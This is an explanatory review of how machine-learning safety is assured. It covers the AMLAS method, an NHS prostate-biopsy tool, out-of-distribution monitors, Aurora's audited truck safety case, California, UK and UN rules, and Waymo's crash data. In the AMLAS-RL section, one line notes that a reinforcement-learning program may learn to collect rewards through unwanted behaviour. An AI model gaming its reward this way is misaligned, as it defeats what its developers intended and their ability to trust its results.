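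Verrill also led Articulate Pro, a study of a commercial AI tool for prostate biopsies at three specialist centres in England's National Health Service (NHS). *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* gives its results. Pathologists used the tool in 1,049 of 1,613 cases. When they used it as a second reader, they changed the initial diagnosis or cancer grade for 21 of 386 patients, and five of those changes could have affected clinical management.

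The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presented the study as evidence of safe deployment. The study measured the tool's effect on diagnosis, clinical decisions and workflow, so it did not test whether a safety case had correctly predicted the hazards or their frequency. Assessing rare errors would also require many more cases. By the 3/p rule, even 1,049 cases without a serious error would support only a claim that such errors occur in fewer than about one in 350 cases.

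### How manufacturers compared AMLAS with their own practice

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) examined how well AMLAS fits into a company's routine. Their *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* was written for NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body in England. They held three one-hour workshops with each of two manufacturers and went through AMLAS's six stages with a prepared list of questions. One company made software that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other made a model that predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, so that the company's staff can coach them.

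Both companies said they considered the wider system and could follow AMLAS. But neither explicitly derived requirements for its model from that system's hazards. Each started from its model's yes-or-no answer and set targets for accuracy, assuming that an accurate model would be safe.

For example, the second company required an "area under the curve" above 0.80, which means the model ranks a patient who will need unplanned care above one who will not more than 80% of the time. The company also wanted no misses associated with extreme events such as death. This target is much more directly related to a hazard than the first, which doesn't show who gets hurt when the model is wrong. Laher and colleagues point out that different types of patient may need different metrics, and that an overall figure can therefore compromise safety.

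Other stages also differed from the companies' practice. Both companies split their data in the usual way, but neither set safety requirements for its relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, or used a development log in its safety process. The second company warned that its engineers might see safety as extra work that distracts from their main job, and that separate verification data might be hard to obtain. The reviewers found the closest agreement on verification, where both companies already tested their models on data held back from training.

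The review also found gaps in AMLAS. AMLAS does not specify where clinicians should take part, or what a hospital must do when it installs someone else's software. The companies and reviewers wanted explicit tests for unfair differences in performance between patient groups, and could not agree which of the four data properties should cover gradual changes in the data. They also thought monitoring and modification needed their own stages.

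Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suits healthcare if it comes with supplementary guidance, which the NHS has since published. Their evidence is limited because nobody applied AMLAS to either product, and the review records only what the companies expected to be able to do. The review was also not independent, because Ibrahim Habli, who helped to write AMLAS, and staff from two health-technology companies co-wrote it. Its unfavourable findings are therefore more persuasive than its favourable conclusion.

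Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), at the University of Warwick and the driverless-car company Wayve, raise some of the same objections in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They describe AMLAS as largely manual, with evidence that is complex and expensive to produce. They were proposing their own framework, so they had a reason to stress the drawbacks, but the manufacturers in the NHS review also wanted to automate most of the logs. Since 2022, York has offered a prototype tool that assembles the argument as a team works, although it does not reduce the cost of collecting data or testing a model.

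### Open questions and monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Paterson and colleagues left three questions open in 2025: how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements, how to justify the data requirements from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid throughout a system's life.

The stop-sign example shows how much depends on the first two. A team can follow every step and still have no good reason for choosing a score of 0.90 rather than 0.95, or for believing it has enough images of heavy rain. AMLAS requires the team to write down a justification, which a reviewer can challenge, but it doesn't provide the knowledge needed to justify those decisions.

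Monitoring in AMLAS has two parts. During operation, the system checks the component's performance against its requirements and switches to another component or mode if performance is inadequate. People also review changes in the surroundings or the organisation that might make the requirements themselves wrong. The prostate hazard needed the second kind of monitoring, because a map can mark too little cancer even on an ordinary sample.

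Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review monitors of the first kind, which detect unfamiliar inputs. One type uses a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so a large error raises an alarm. Other monitors measure how far an input is from the training examples, or treat low confidence in the model's answer as a warning. The last method can fail because neural networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data.

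When a monitor raises an alarm, the system can request human help or switch to a safer mode with reduced performance. A rise in unfamiliar inputs over months can reveal a gradual change, and developers may then need to retrain the model and revise the safety case. Before deployment, the images a monitor rejects can expose gaps in the training data.

Hodge and colleagues distinguish several reasons why a sign detector might fail. The sign may be outside the car's operational design domain, as a Chinese sign would be for a car made for Europe. A rare European sign is within that domain, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training images do contain. A monitor that only compares inputs with the training data could easily miss this last problem, because the input would resemble the training images.

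A car may handle an unfamiliar scene safely but make a fatal mistake in an ordinary one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is not the same as detecting unsafe ones. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a monitor's accuracy as a measure of safety. Inputs that closely resemble the training data but have a different meaning are especially hard to detect, and a monitor sensitive enough to detect them may also react to harmless noise. SMIRK's monitor, for example, rejected some real pedestrians along with the false detections.

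The monitor therefore needs its own safety argument. Hodge and colleagues report that little work exists on verifying such monitors for safety-critical use, and that test results depend heavily on which unfamiliar examples the researchers choose. Most studies also examine the effect on the ML component rather than on the vehicle or patient. A monitor can support the claim that a system recognises some departures from its assumed conditions, but resting the whole safety case on it would be unwise.

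### Components that learn by trial and error

AMLAS mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before putting it into use. Paterson and colleagues say it needs further work for other kinds of learning, and generative models are not their main concern.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. It has no fixed set of labelled examples, and whether an action is safe may depend on what happens many steps later. The AI Clinician learned this way, so its developers were already using AMLAS outside the type of machine learning it mainly covers.

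*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The scoping stage stays the same. The data stage produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of data sets, and the four data properties apply to the simulator. To be accurate, for example, the simulator must reproduce how the real machine moves. Developers must also log the reward function, because the program may learn to collect rewards through unwanted behaviour.

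The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out. It must succeed in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 1,000 internal tests, it reached the goal in 60.2% of missions, collided in about 7.6%, and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. The developers passed it to the verification team.

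The verifiers first ran 500 missions with random starting positions and got similar results. They then ran another 250 with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle. Its success rate fell to 57.6%, and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the vehicle had failed two of the three requirements and that the team should return to the data stage. The developers did not have access to the verification plan, so the example shows why independent testers should look for difficult situations instead of repeating the developers' tests.

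With 1,000 missions, the margin of error around 60.2% is about three percentage points either way, so the first pass could easily have been luck. The later failure on success rate could be luck too, because a vehicle that succeeds exactly 60% of the time would do that badly in about a quarter of such tests.

The requirement on unsafe zones limits the time in each mission, but the test results give only an average, and an average of 15.9 steps can include many missions with more than 20. The formal version of the requirements also seems to contain a mistake. As printed, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped, so the vehicle would have to crash in at least 60% of missions. The reported results fit the intended meaning, but translating requirements into formal notation is clearly difficult, even for specialists working on a small example.

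AMLAS-RL is still a worked illustration, at stage 1 of the scale. All five authors work at York, and they plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot. Imrie and colleagues also describe a safety case by Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues for a reinforcement-learning component on a small physical vehicle, the Quanser QCar. That team used only three of the AMLAS stages and applied them after the component was built. The team could document and check the component, but could not use safety requirements to guide its development, which is one of the main purposes of AMLAS.

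### Claims of industrial use

The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy says in *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* that industries "across the globe" have used the method since its launch. The Centre also says that organisations have made AMLAS part of their safety processes and that new standards refer to it.

Good evidence supports the claim that AMLAS has influenced guidance. Paterson and colleagues cite documents from Britain's defence laboratory and the NHS, as well as ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles. A reference to AMLAS in such a document shows that experts consider the method useful, but not that a company has followed it or that the resulting product was safer.

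There is much less evidence of AMLAS being used on products. The Centre directs readers to three detailed examples, SMIRK, the wildfire alert and the AI Clinician, all of which are research systems. Ireland says Craft Prospect went on to use AMLAS in work on other autonomous space technologies, which suggests at least one company found it worth continuing. Other companies may have used it without publishing their safety cases, which can contain commercial secrets. Such use may well be common, but outsiders cannot learn from it whether the method exposed dangerous faults, what it cost or where it failed.

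Paterson and colleagues are more cautious about AMLAS than the Centre is in its publicity. They describe the published studies as "some evidence of applicability" and list larger, real-world deployments as future work. They are also running further case studies to assess qualitatively whether the method is feasible and produces a clear safety case. The results could improve AMLAS, but they would not show whether its safety cases predict what happens in use.

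The work on the prostate-cancer tool applies AMLAS up to stage 3. Regulators had already approved the tool, but that approval did not include a review of the later deployment safety case. None of the published applications reports an independent assessor's verdict on a product's AMLAS safety case, or compares the failure rates predicted in such a case with those observed in the field.

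## Aurora's audited safety case and the rules that now require such cases

Aurora, an American company that hauls freight in driverless trucks, has had an outside firm review its safety case. The trucks use deep learning to recognise objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), the software that plans the truck's movements combines learning with fixed rules. Engineers write rules such as stopping at red lights, and the system learns from expert drivers how to behave within those rules. A rule about red lights works only if the truck recognises the light, so the safety case still depends on learned perception.

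### How the standards divide the work

If a truck fails to react to a person crouching beside a broken-down car because a camera has lost power, the problem falls under ISO 26262, which deals with faults. Engineers work out what harm could follow if each function of the vehicle malfunctioned, and use this to derive safety goals and requirements. Aurora's trucks have redundant steering, braking, power and computing, and a fault management system that can, for example, pull the truck over after a tyre blowout.

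ISO 21448 covers problems that occur even though every part works, such as when the system does not recognise a crouching person. The standard sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. Ice is a known danger for Aurora's trucks, so the company keeps them off icy roads. The hardest situations are unsafe ones that nobody has thought of. Aurora gives the example of a developer who never considered that another truck might be carrying windmill blades. The company searches for such situations through brainstorming, road and track tests, and simulation. It can fix or avoid each one it finds, but nobody can count how many remain.

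The cause may also be that the training data contains too few crouching people. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two older standards to AI elements and covers many of the same topics as AMLAS.

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address, so that assessors can check the case's thoroughness in a repeatable way. The standard sets no maximum crash rate. Beuse and Lieu (2023), writing for Aurora in *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, call it the first standard to cover all of safety assurance for automated vehicles. Aurora had to add its own claims about road tests with a human supervisor because UL 4600 deliberately excludes such tests.

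### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim of Aurora's safety case is that its self-driving vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora (2023) divides this into five claims and has published the top four levels of the argument. The examples below come from the company's 2025 safety report.

| Claim | What Aurora asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G1. Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | Tests of merging, lane changes and reactions to pedestrians |
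| G2. Fail-safe | It remains acceptably safe when something breaks | Pulling over after a tyre blowout |
| G3. Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves every unreasonable risk that it identifies | Tracking how often trucks brake hard |
| G4. Resilient | The vehicle is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Protection against cyberattacks |
| G5. Trustworthy | The company behind the vehicle is trustworthy | A safety management system and outside advisers |

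Each claim splits into smaller ones until a team can support them with evidence. The number of claims depends on how the truck operates. Aurora (2022) counted about 200 for driving with a human operator on board, almost 500 for driving without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. The safety case for driving without an operator omits claims about hiring and training operators and adds claims about the truck's ability to stop safely by itself.

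Beuse and Lieu follow one branch of G5 down to claim G5.1.1.1.3, which says that the company keeps reviewing the industry's current standards and best practices and records how it follows them. The claim names no standards, so that the company can drop an outdated one without rewriting the argument. The evidence might include a procedure for finding new standards, a library of those already found, and documents showing how Aurora conforms to each. Beuse and Lieu also expect records under G1 that trace the standards to requirements for the vehicle.

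An auditor can check all of this from documents, but it could also be true of a truck that fails to detect pedestrians. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) therefore calls for both product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence that people produced those results with enough rigour and independence.

The most striking product evidence in the 2025 report comes from Aurora's simulations of fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 cases, Aurora's system could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and the company reports that the system would have prevented all 29. Even if these were a random sample of dangerous situations, 29 successes would support only the claim that the system fails in fewer than about one in ten of them. The sample also includes only crashes caused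 by humans, so it cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as braking hard on an empty motorway.

Aurora's own executives decide whether the case is good enough. If the system fails a requirement in testing, the company can fix the problem, reduce the risk, or have its Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, accept the risk. The company has to accept some risks, but the leaders who accept them also have a launch date to meet. An outside reviewer can ask which risks the board accepted and why.

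### What Edge Case examined

Aurora hired Edge Case, an engineering firm that specialises in autonomous systems, to review the safety case in the first quarter of 2026. Edge Case (2026) announced the result in June. Over three months, its reviewers examined the structure of the entire safety case and a sample of its claims. They compared the safety case with the safety elements listed by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and other industry guidance.

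Edge Case's reviewers concluded that Aurora's safety case is "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". Edge Case says it chose for itself what to evaluate and confirmed that Aurora's claims are "backed by hard facts". Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* describes the sample of evidence as representative.

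Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. The companies say he has no part in selecting projects and does not review or influence the content of reports. That may well be true, but the reviewers would have known that their client's chief executive helps govern their firm. An audit by a firm with no such tie would be more convincing.

The announcement does not state how many claims the reviewers sampled, how many they found poorly supported, or what Aurora changed as a result. The sample size matters because a small sample can easily miss unsupported claims. If reviewers drew 50 claims at random from 500, they would miss a single unsupported claim 90% of the time. If ten claims were unsupported, they would still miss all ten about 35% of the time. Experienced reviewers would do better by concentrating on the riskiest claims, but readers cannot tell how far Edge Case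 did so.

An audit of this kind can find a claim with no evidence behind it, test results from an outdated software version, or a hazard listed in the standards that the company overlooked. It can also show whether engineers keep the safety case up to date. However, an audit cannot establish how often the trucks will crash. The top claim contains no rate that later experience could contradict, and three months of reviewing documents cannot replace the hundreds of millions of miles of driving needed to support a claim about deaths. A document review also might not reveal that a simulator misrepresents how a crouching person appears to the sensors.

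In an earlier audit, in 2024, the German testing company TÜV SÜD examined something even less directly related to driving: Aurora's safety management system, the company's procedures for handling risk. It found that Aurora had consistently implemented an industry best practice for such systems, according to Business Wire.

Aurora's safety case has reached stage 3 of the scale and a weak form of stage 4, because the outside reviewer worked for Aurora and could not stop the trucks, as a regulator could. Beuse (Aurora's chief safety officer) and Lieu advised against making safety cases compulsory because companies might then treat them as a box-ticking exercise, a worry that Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety". California has now made them compulsory.

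### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles completed new rules on 28 April 2026 that open the state to driverless heavy trucks for the first time. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. At each stage of testing, most vehicles must drive at least 50,000 miles and heavy trucks at least 500,000. Trucks may drive up to 400,000 of those miles in other states if the company supplies the reports California requires.

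Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that no other state requires a set number of test miles. Such thresholds can prove little. Based on RAND's injury rate for human drivers, a car ten times as likely as a human driver to injure someone would still have a 46% chance of completing both stages, 100,000 miles in all, without an injury. Over the million miles required for trucks, a truck with ten times the human injury rate would almost certainly injure someone, but one with ten times the human death rate would still have a 90% chance of causing no deaths. The thresholds can therefore expose very bad systems, but the DMV must rely on other evidence to judge the rest.

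Much of that evidence must come from the safety case. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a "comprehensive description" of the safety case that covers faults, inadequate performance of a working system, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) counts 14 safety areas that the evidence must address.

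The DMV receives a description of the safety case and need not see all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the full evidence may be highly technical and voluminous, so manufacturers must explain how it supports the case. The DMV can ask for more. It also declined to prescribe a single standard because, it said, no overarching one exists for automated driving. Submitting a description spares companies needless work, but a reviewer who reads only the description depends on the company's own account of its weakest evidence.

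Outside experts may help with the review, and the DMV told worried companies that contracts would require these experts to keep information confidential. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, complained that the revised draft did not publicly define how the DMV would select and qualify the experts. Selection matters because few people can judge a safety case for a learned driving system, and many of them probably work for the system's makers or their competitors.

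Before granting a deployment permit, the DMV must give public notice and find that the vehicle does not pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington notes that the rules do not define this term. The DMV can also revoke permits, and had already suspended those of the driverless taxi company Cruise in 2023.

A company with a permit must apply again to make any of seven specified changes, including changes to the level of automation or the days of operation. Its application must include an updated description of the safety case, and it must complete at least 25,000 more miles of testing for most vehicles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks. These requirements partly address the problem that operating experience in one setting may not carry over to another.

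The rules also change what companies must report. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven. Researchers could use the miles to measure exposure and the hard braking to count precursor events. Companies previously had to report every disengagement, or exit from automated mode. The DMV dropped these reports because they included precautionary interventions and, in its view, gave no meaningful insight into safety.

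The change may leave some failures unreported. In a test car, a reportable system failure is now a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably and makes the test driver take over. If the driver brakes because a fully working detector failed to detect a pedestrian, a company might reasonably decide that nothing malfunctioned. It would then omit the kind of failure that ISO 21448 addresses, unless the braking was hard enough to be reportable in its own right.

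Companies could apply under the rules from late April 2026. The DMV's announcement and the two law firms' accounts appeared within weeks of that date, too early to show how strictly the department judges a safety case. The rules may change. Covington reports that the Teamsters union in California has vowed legal action, and Sidley describes a bill in Congress, the SELF-DRIVE Act, that would stop states from restricting automated driving systems whose makers have developed a safety case. California, by contrast, uses the safety case as a reason to examine a vehicle.

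### Great Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the British government must publish a Statement of Safety Principles that defines how safe a self-driving vehicle has to be. The draft of June 2026 sets the standard at that of a careful and competent human driver, the same comparison that Paterson and colleagues used for their stop-sign detector. In *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, techUK welcomes this as a materially higher standard than the average driver. The draft contains ten principles based on observable driving behaviour and sets no numerical targets.

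Principles about behaviour let an investigator ask of a single near miss whether a careful driver would have left more room, without waiting for a hundred million miles of data. They are less useful for deciding how many lapses are too many, because even careful drivers sometimes make mistakes. Someone will still have to set that limit. The technology trade association techUK wants further guidance and some flexibility in how the government applies the principles.

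The full regime is due to start in 2027. Parliament must approve the final Statement before it takes effect, so officials cannot yet have used it to decide an application. The government expects to consult on the rest of the regulatory framework around the turn of the year. Until it settles those rules, companies cannot know exactly what evidence they must submit or who will be allowed to read it. The Act also allows permits for automated passenger services, which the government intends to use for pilots before the full regime begins. A successful pilot would provide operating experience, but it would not test how well officials can apply principles that are not yet in force.

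### The UN regulations

The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted two regulations on 24 June 2026, its first for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the UN Regulation, national authorities approve types of vehicle and recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is intended for countries to write into their own law. These countries include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

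Under the proposal for the second of these, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test its vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case showing that the system can perform the whole driving task. It must also monitor the vehicles in use and report on their safety. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March, Japan's co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that both texts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

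This approach suits a technology that no fixed set of tests can cover, but it makes the result depend heavily on the reviewer. Two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, and under the UN Regulation the more lenient authority's approval would also be valid in other countries. A draft guidance document, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, may reduce these differences. It explains how to judge whether a simulation is credible, what a safety case must contain and which events companies must report, without adding new obligations.

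Under the UN Regulation, the national authority assesses the manufacturer's evidence before approving a vehicle. Such authorities ordinarily keep manufacturers' files confidential, so outsiders may learn little beyond whether a vehicle was approved. The forum's vote did not approve any vehicle. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the regulations as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology. Reports from vehicles in use could eventually provide some validation if the approved safety cases contain predictions specific enough to compare with them.

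## Waymo's driverless cars and their record to 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It has published its criteria for approving new software, and it publishes data on its crashes and the miles its cars have driven. This makes it possible to examine whether its cars are safer than human drivers and, if so, how much of the difference is due to the approval process.

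### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", following industry standards and regulators. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the company's argument that its cars meet this standard. The argument has three layers: the vehicle and its computers, its driving, and the service around it, such as maintenance and remote assistance. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle et al., 2025) explains how the company approves a release, which is a fixed combination of software and hardware in a given vehicle for a given use. Reviewers judge each release against twelve criteria.

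| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Analyses of how faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse could cause harm, and checks that the remedies work |
| 2. Cybersecurity | Known weaknesses, rated by the difficulty of an attack and its consequences |
| 3. Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement, and the risk from any requirement without a pass |
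| 4. Collision avoidance | Simulated conflicts that other road users start |
| 5. Predicted collision risk | Estimated crashes per million miles at each level of severity |
| 6. Impeded progress | Estimated rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| 7. Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios, and how often the car complies in traffic |
| 8. Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
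| 9. High severity | Behaviour in scenarios likely to cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst plausible harm |
| 11. Risk management | Gaps between intended and actual behaviour, and whether engineers close them on time |
| 12. Field safety | Monitoring of cars in service, with the option of suspending the service |

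Reviewers use some criteria, such as collision avoidance, to judge the car, and others to judge whether the engineers have finished their work. When another driver runs a red light in the simulator, for example, the reviewers compare the result with that of a model driver who is sober and already watching the danger. The scenario counts in the software's favour if it avoids a crash that the model driver would have had, or makes the crash less severe. Each group of similar scenarios has its own pass mark.

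To predict collision risk, engineers combine data on crashes and near misses from testing and earlier operation with simulations of how such events could have turned out. They estimate the new release's crash rate per million miles and compare it with the rates for human drivers and earlier releases. Unlike Aurora's top claim, this estimate is numerical and could be proved wrong by field experience.

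Three groups take part in the decision. Each method's owner proposes targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The Safety Board then approves or changes the targets, and it alone approves the release.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The board can limit the fleet's total mileage, allow more miles in one city than another, or start with a few cars and watch whether they perform as predicted. For example, it may approve a release for rain but allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain.

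No formula combines the twelve results. The reviewers weigh them together, and Favarò and colleagues write that a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome. That is sensible when the evidence is so varied, but it allows a strong result in one area to excuse a weak one in another. Waymo has published what its reviewers consider but not the targets, so outsiders cannot tell which results would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Other companies also have difficulty deciding when a system is safe enough, and *In the Driver's Seat*, an interview study of driverless-car testing (2026), found no generally effective way of doing so.

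Everyone in this process works for Waymo. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another reviewer checks the safety case for bias. These checks should catch some mistakes, but they do not remove the commercial pressure to launch.

### The crash record and its human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety page. The company reports 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. It counts every crash in which something touched a Waymo car in traffic, regardless of who was at fault.

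The second percentage is based on far fewer events. Based on the published rates, Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,024. They had three crashes with a serious injury or death, where it predicts about 58. That difference is still far too large to be due to chance. If the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in these serious crashes is roughly 85% to 99%.

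Raw crash counts without mileage can give the opposite impression. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) points out that the fleet had expanded and that the crash rate per mile fell.

Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and total vehicle mileage in the areas where the company's cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Because crash rates vary within a city, they give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They cannot adjust for time of day, since the public mileage figures are annual averages. Kristofer Kusano, a Waymo researcher, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi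 safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) that the company knows exactly when and where its own cars drove, but that this is harder to establish for human drivers.

The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo explains why with an example in which two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. Counting crashes gives a rate of one per 200 miles, while counting crashed vehicles gives one per 100 miles. A driverless car that crashes after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but its rate would look twice as high as theirs if the benchmark counted crashes.

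Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones. Based on a federal estimate, the company assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported to police. To compensate, it divides the human benchmark by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main finding does not depend on it.

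Waymo applies no such correction to serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers. But the comparison could favour Waymo in another way, because the company counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Even if two such cases turned out to be serious, five crashes against 58 would still be a reduction of 91%.

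### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a research body funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) addressed the reporting problem by removing from the driverless record the incidents that people would not normally report, rather than adjusting the human figures. Two of its authors had earlier written recommendations for such studies with Waymo researchers.

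The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. After removing duplicates, they had 977 separate incidents. They excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control, and those that weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate touching a car. They also dropped two with unusable descriptions, which left 736.

For each of the 736 incidents, the three authors asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 (22%). The incidents cover all companies and include cars with test drivers. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles.

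| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

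The Austin result is almost meaningless because it rests on only two crashes. At the human rate, one would expect 1.9 crashes in the 555,000 miles Waymo drove. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 3% higher. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

San Francisco's smaller reduction may be partly due to geography. Waymo drove mainly in the city, but the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. Phoenix's reduction may be overstated, because the damage threshold for reporting a crash is $300 in Arizona, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas.

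The result depends heavily on the screening, which relied on judgements about brief descriptions that the companies wrote and often partly censored. If all 372 of Waymo's driverless incidents had counted, its rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. If only the 25 definite cases had counted, it would have been 0.5, or 88% below the human rate.

The judgements were checked against mentions of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the excluded cases. Counting every incident with police involvement instead would give a total of about 180 across all companies, not far above 159. The judgements therefore look reasonable overall, although some may be wrong.

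IIHS finds 81% fewer crashes with injury or death, and Waymo finds 82% fewer injury crashes. Yet the two studies use very different rates for human drivers, 1.49 per million miles for IIHS and 3.77 for Waymo. In San Francisco the difference is more than fivefold, 1.27 against 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of that, and the rest probably comes mainly from Waymo's concentration on the busiest streets. The overall reductions still match because IIHS also counts fewer of Waymo's own crashes. The overall result is more believable because two methods with different weaknesses agree on it, but a figure for a single city needs more caution.

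IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues had no mileage for Cruise. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes of the kind people would report, but without mileage, no one can tell from them whether it drove better or worse than Waymo or than people. Teoh and colleagues ask NHTSA to require mileage by month and place, separately for cars with and without a human supervisor. They also ask it to record standard details of damage and injury, because researchers cannot keep reading thousands of descriptions by hand. IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

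### Comparing a driverless car with the average driver

The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues consider comparisons with this average useful but warn that a lower crash rate does not make a driverless service "safe". Great Britain's draft principles set a higher standard, that of a careful and competent driver.

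Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change road safety as it is now, with drunk drivers included. It also points out that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Both points are fair. Waymo's internal tests already use a model of an attentive driver, but only in simulation. To match Waymo's injury record on the road, careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average. Some may, but this can't be checked without the missing mileage data.

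The age of the vehicles seems to explain very little of the difference, although newer cars protect people better and often brake automatically. In a Swiss Re and Waymo study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars built from 2018 to 2021.

Empty cars are a more serious complication. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31 crashes, 19% involved a reported or possible injury, compared with 45% when the car was occupied. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. If a taxi's passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the miles the taxi drives empty add traffic and protect no one from a crash.

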